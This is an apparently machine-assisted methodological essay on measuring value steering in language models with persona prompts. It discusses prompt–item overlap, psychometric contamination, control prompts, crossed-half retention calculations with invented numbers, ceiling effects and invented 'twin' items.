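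The prompt's wording should come from a source unconnected with the scoring items. Schwartz's definitions don't qualify if the study uses the Portrait Values Questionnaire, because the portraits partly derive from them. Interviews, diaries or chat messages like the ones Yun and colleagues collected would be better. Ideally, the person who writes the prompt has never read the scoring items.

Researchers often try several versions of a prompt and keep the best. This does little harm if they choose the prompt on one set of questions and report results on another. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated users, used 162 test situations to choose each model's prompt format and 477 others for the results. It also set numerical pass marks, such as keeping at least 90 percent of the prompt's intended effect.

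The next step is to find out who wrote each of the two texts, what they based it on, and whether both texts share a source. The Best-Worst scale behind Rozen and colleagues' anchors would have failed this check. Looking for shared words isn't enough. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a language model writes chatbot replies that express a statement from the World Values Survey, but it is told never to mention the survey or the statement. A persona built from the same survey could closely match such a reply while sharing hardly any words with it.

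Prompts that a language model writes need particular care. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* tested models on published items with the most informative word hidden. GPT-5 supplied the missing word in 79 percent of cases, averaged over four inventories. A model that can complete the items this reliably may put their phrases into a persona without being asked.

### Scoring and publishing

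Before scoring, the researcher measures lexical and semantic overlap for every pair of prompt and item. The contamination study provides a baseline for semantic overlap because it compares published items with short definitions of what they measure. The average cosine was 0.41 for PVQ-40 and 0.30 for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. A prompt that scores well above the average for its questionnaire, using the same embedding software, is closer to the items than a plain definition would be. The researcher should also set the threshold for "low overlap" in advance, because changing it afterwards can change retention.

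The model then answers the overlapping and low-overlap items in the same format, with and without the prompt. The study also needs a second instrument and at least one task without a questionnaire. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* is a good example of broad testing. It uses two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, dilemmas in which two values conflict, and 284 items from *Value Portrait*, the set that Han and colleagues built from real questions. But these tests all use Schwartz's values, so a stricter study would add a test based on a different theory.

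Some technical choices also affect the result. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared models with people on the World Values Survey. Their apparent similarity changed significantly depending on whether the model answered at once or reasoned first, and on whether it gave its most likely answer or a random sample. Two common similarity measures also agreed only weakly. A researcher who fixes these choices beforehand can't pick the most flattering combination after seeing the results.

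A study should publish every prompt in full, including the controls, and the result for every item. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) prints its 30 persona descriptions word for word, along with the template and one complete example for each task. Item-level results let readers set a different cutoff between high and low overlap and check whether the gain depends on one copied item.

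### Controls for wording

Four controls help show where a gain comes from. The invented examples here are for a study that steers a model toward protecting nature.

| Control | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed items | The three nature items, each marked "very much like me" | The most that overlap alone could yield |
| Same words, no endorsement | "The library has a shelf on protecting the natural environment." | The effect of the words themselves |
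| Unrelated value, same form | "You are a person who greatly values excitement." | The effect of any persona, or of the sentence pattern |
| Reversed items | "She doesn't care what happens to nature." | Whether the model rates these items low, as it should |

The gain from the endorsed items sets an upper limit on how much of the steering prompt's gain overlap could explain. If the items raise the nature score by 1.6 points and the steering prompt raises it by 1.5, overlap could explain the whole gain. The limit may be too high, because a model can also infer things about a person from endorsed items, as some models did from a completed questionnaire in the study by Yehudai and colleagues.

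The prompt that uses the same words without endorsing the value should have almost no effect. Kocielnik and colleagues found that their control for task vocabulary had no more effect than random directions on either questionnaire or either task, which makes their other results more credible.

The unrelated value should sit about a quarter of the way around Schwartz's circle from the target, because scores for neighbouring and opposite values should change anyway. Several such prompts are better than one. With hundreds of repetitions, even a trivial gain differs reliably from zero, so it is better to compare the gain with the spread of effects from unrelated personas, much as the risk-taking experiment used random directions.

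Ren and colleagues show why this control is necessary. They changed only a simulated user's appetite for risk, then asked the model to choose between a tangerine phone case and a grey one, and its choice of colour often changed. Even when the prompt added that the user had no consistent leaning on colour, 38 to 76 percent of the test situations, depending on the model, still showed a shift above the researchers' threshold. When the prompt gave the user a definite colour preference, the figure was at most 3.6 percent.

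Naming a preference for everything else is also only a partial solution, because it can weaken the intended effect. In one model, specifying a preference at one end of the unrelated scale reduced the effect of the risk description to 82 percent of its original size. Ren and colleagues therefore report both stability on unrelated choices and the effect on the target. If they reported only stability, a model unaffected by the prompt would look perfectly controlled.

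Reversed items are easy to confuse with reordered answers. In *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of two-option scenarios, the option that counts toward the score comes second in 129 of the 141 items whose direction the researchers could identify. Swapping the options checks whether the model prefers whichever comes second, but it doesn't create a reversed item, because the statements keep their meaning.

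### A crossed example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher splits a value's six questionnaire items into halves A and B. The researcher writes prompt A from half A only and prompt B from half B only, then scores both prompts on all six items. The table shows invented average ratings on a six-point scale, with the gain over the unsteered model in brackets.

| | Half A | Half B |
|---|---|---|
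| No prompt | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Prompt A | 5.2 (+2.0) | 4.2 (+0.6) |
| Prompt B | 4.4 (+1.2) | 4.6 (+1.0) |

Retention is a prompt's gain on the other half divided by its gain on its own half. For prompt A it is 0.6 ÷ 2.0, or 0.3, which looks like heavy dependence on overlap. For prompt B it is 1.2 ÷ 1.0, or 1.2, which looks like no dependence. The two results disagree because the items in half A respond more strongly to both prompts.

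Crossing cancels this difference, because each half serves once as the prompt's own half and once as the other half. The own-half gains add up to 3.0 and the other-half gains to 1.8, so retention is 1.8 ÷ 3.0, or 0.6. In symbols, let s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>B</sub> be the own-half gains, and suppose that a share r of each half's gain remains when the prompt comes from the other half. Then:

Retention = (r × s<sub>B</sub> + r × s<sub>A</sub>) ÷ (s<sub>A</sub> + s<sub>B</sub>) = r

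This assumes that the prompts are equally strong. If prompt B were twice as strong, its gains would be 2.4 and 2.0, and the same calculation would give 3.0 ÷ 4.0, or 0.75. It is safer to multiply the two separate retentions and take the square root. The result is √(0.3 × 1.2), or 0.6, in both cases, because doubling both of prompt B's gains doesn't change their ratio. But this method doesn't work if an own-half gain is close to zero or any gain is negative.

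The researcher should choose the method of averaging beforehand. Kocielnik and colleagues used three methods to calculate retention for the behavioural effect of their task instructions, and got 0.14, 0.17 and 0.32 from closely related data.

### Ceilings and short scales

Crossing does not correct for a ceiling. Suppose half A starts at 4.8 instead of 3.2, so its ratings can rise by only 1.2 points. Prompt A's gain on its own half shrinks from 2.0 to 1.2, while prompt B's gain on the same items stays at 1.2. Retention rises to 1.8 ÷ 2.2, or 0.82 (0.77 with the square-root method), which makes the model look less dependent on overlap even though its dependence has not changed.

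The error will usually go in this direction, because own-half gains tend to be larger and reach the top of the scale first. One remedy is to steer away from the value, with prompts describing someone who doesn't care about it, so that high ratings have room to fall. If the researcher has access to answer probabilities, another remedy is to score those, as Kocielnik and colleagues did.

PVQ-57 has three items per value, so any split leaves one item in a half by itself. Half of the design then depends on that item, which is a problem if it is unusually vague. A better option is to write one prompt from each item and score all three prompts on all three items. This produces three gains on the items the prompts were written from and six on the other items. Dividing the average of the six by the average of the three cancels differences in sensitivity in the same way. But a one-sentence profile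 contains little detail, and the items may share words. For instance, the nature items all refer to nature, so a prompt written from any one of them overlaps with the other two.

Combining two of the narrow values gives more items to split. Self-direction then has six, which can form two halves in ten ways. Each half should mix items about independent thought with items about independent action. Otherwise, low retention could reflect the difference between thought and action.

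### What each remedy still lets through

Splitting the items is only one way to reduce overlap, and every alternative has gaps of its own.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording items | Copied words | Matching by meaning, and knowledge of what the items measure |
| Splitting items | Copying from the items behind the prompt | Words the halves share, and a memorised scoring rule |
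| Changing the instrument | The original items and scoring rule | A shared theory, and a general tendency to agree |
| Writing fresh items | Memorised items | Matching by meaning, and doubt about what the items measure |
| Using real-world queries | Items written to fit a definition | Inferences about the described person, and effects of the rating scale |
| Measuring behaviour | The rating scale | Wording that the prompt and task share, and role-play |

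Rewording the items is easy but leaves intact much of what a model has learned about the questionnaire. The 21 models in the contamination study identified which trait or value an item measures almost perfectly, scoring 0.94 out of 1 on average, and they could probably do the same with a paraphrase. When asked to produce a particular score, GPT-5 missed by only 0.1 points on average, while random answers on a six-point scale would miss by about 2.2. Rewording can also make an item a worse measure. *GYROval* describes a trade-off: keeping the original phrasing supports claims that the question is valid but makes it more likely that the model has seen it.

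New items avoid that exposure, but nobody yet knows whether they measure the intended value. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) uses 18 new dilemmas based on the vocabulary of Schwartz's values and moral foundations. The paper states that the dilemmas are not a psychometric scale and that the researchers didn't check whether independent raters agreed on what each item contrasts. This is acceptable there because the paper studies an estimation method and makes no claims about the values, but a steering study needs stronger evidence that its items measure the intended value.

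Reading an item and deciding which value it expresses is unreliable. When Han and colleagues checked samples from two value datasets against people's ratings and value scores, only 5 percent of the sampled items from one and 10 percent from the other matched their labels.

A behavioural task also needs to be checked for overlap with the prompt. In the card task, Kocielnik and colleagues got a larger effect from an instruction about quantity than from one about risk.

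### Items that the model has no stored knowledge of

A study can test for the influence of memory by pairing each familiar item with an invented one. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* to see whether a model simulating a person could rate a product unfamiliar to that person without drawing on its own knowledge of the product. For each real product, ingredient or organisation, they invented a counterpart of similar form, such as "Psyllyer humb" for "Psyllium husk". (This is a different team from the one behind the *Inertia* study.)

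They generated 1,158 candidate twins and discarded 697 that at least one model in the study claimed to recognise. They also compared the names' letter patterns, length in tokens, and predictability. The final set contained 178 real items, each with one twin. They excluded fourteen other real items that had no twins left.

The models then played people with little knowledge of the subject and rated both items in each pair from 1 to 7. In the main condition, the prompt said that the person had never heard of the item. A model that followed this should give a real item and its twin about the same rating.

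Real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher than their twins on average, and all five models showed a positive difference. But in a separate check with two of the models, the simulated people never claimed to know a real item in 96 questions per model. A model's answers could therefore correctly indicate that the simulated person didn't know an item, while its ratings still depended on the item being real.

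A steering study needs to break down its results by type of question, because averaging over items that respond in opposite directions could hide effects. For example, items with a bad record had an average difference close to zero, at 0.08, but the difference was −0.36 in subject areas where the question was directly about a hazard and +0.44 where it was about something else, such as buying from a company.

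The twins weren't perfect substitutes. Without any persona, those based on well-regarded items scored 0.79 points higher than those based on badly regarded ones, so the invented names carried some hint of good or bad. The study also used only one twin per item, relied on its own models for the screening, and made no comparison with people who really didn't know the items. Lee and colleagues accept that part of the difference could come from the form of the names.

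For value steering, a twin must still express the value, so it can't be a meaningless name. It could keep the sentence pattern and replace a familiar subject with an invented one. For example, the published tradition item about religious customs might have the twin "It is important to her to celebrate Orrin Night as her family always has." This twin is still recognisably about tradition, but the model can't have memorised it. If a tradition prompt raises the score on the published item more than the score on the twin, memory may explain the difference, provided that the two items overlap equally with the prompt and are equally sensitive.

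Screening would also have to change. A model should be able to tell that the twin is about tradition even without having seen it before, so asking which value the twin measures wouldn't show whether it had. Asking the model to supply a hidden word, as the contamination study did, would be a better test.

### When items are too far from the prompt

The less an item resembles the prompt, the less likely copying explains a gain. But such an item may measure a different value, or no value in particular. Suppose a prompt about nature raises the overlapping items by 2 points and an item about cycling to work by 0.4, so retention is 0.2. The model may have relied on matching items to the prompt's wording. Or cycling to work may depend so much on fitness and the length of the commute that nature lovers hardly differ from anyone else on that item. We can't tell from the model's answers which explanation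 is right.

Human data can help if the same people answer both sets of items. Suppose that people who score 1 point higher on the overlapping items score only 0.2 points higher on the cycling item. A human-like shift would then produce a retention of 0.2. If the human difference is 0.8 points instead, a model with a retention of 0.2 shows only a quarter of the human-like shift on the cycling item. This comparison isn't exact, because differences between people needn't have the same pattern as changes that a prompt causes.

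Unreliable questionnaires make the human link look weaker than it is. If the true difference is 0.8 points and the overlapping items have a reliability of 0.57, the average for PVQ-21, the observed difference will be about 0.46. A model that shifts by 0.2 points will then appear to achieve 43 percent of the human shift instead of 25 percent. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the observed difference by the reliability.

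Collecting such data is the main expense. Han and colleagues recruited 681 people and obtained about 46 ratings for each response. They chose that number to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, but the standard calculation requires about 85 ratings. With 46, the chance is only slightly above 50 percent, so they probably rejected many distant items that were related to a value. Still, a researcher working with Schwartz's ten values can use the items Han and colleagues published, choosing those that overlap least with the steering prompt, without surveying anyone.
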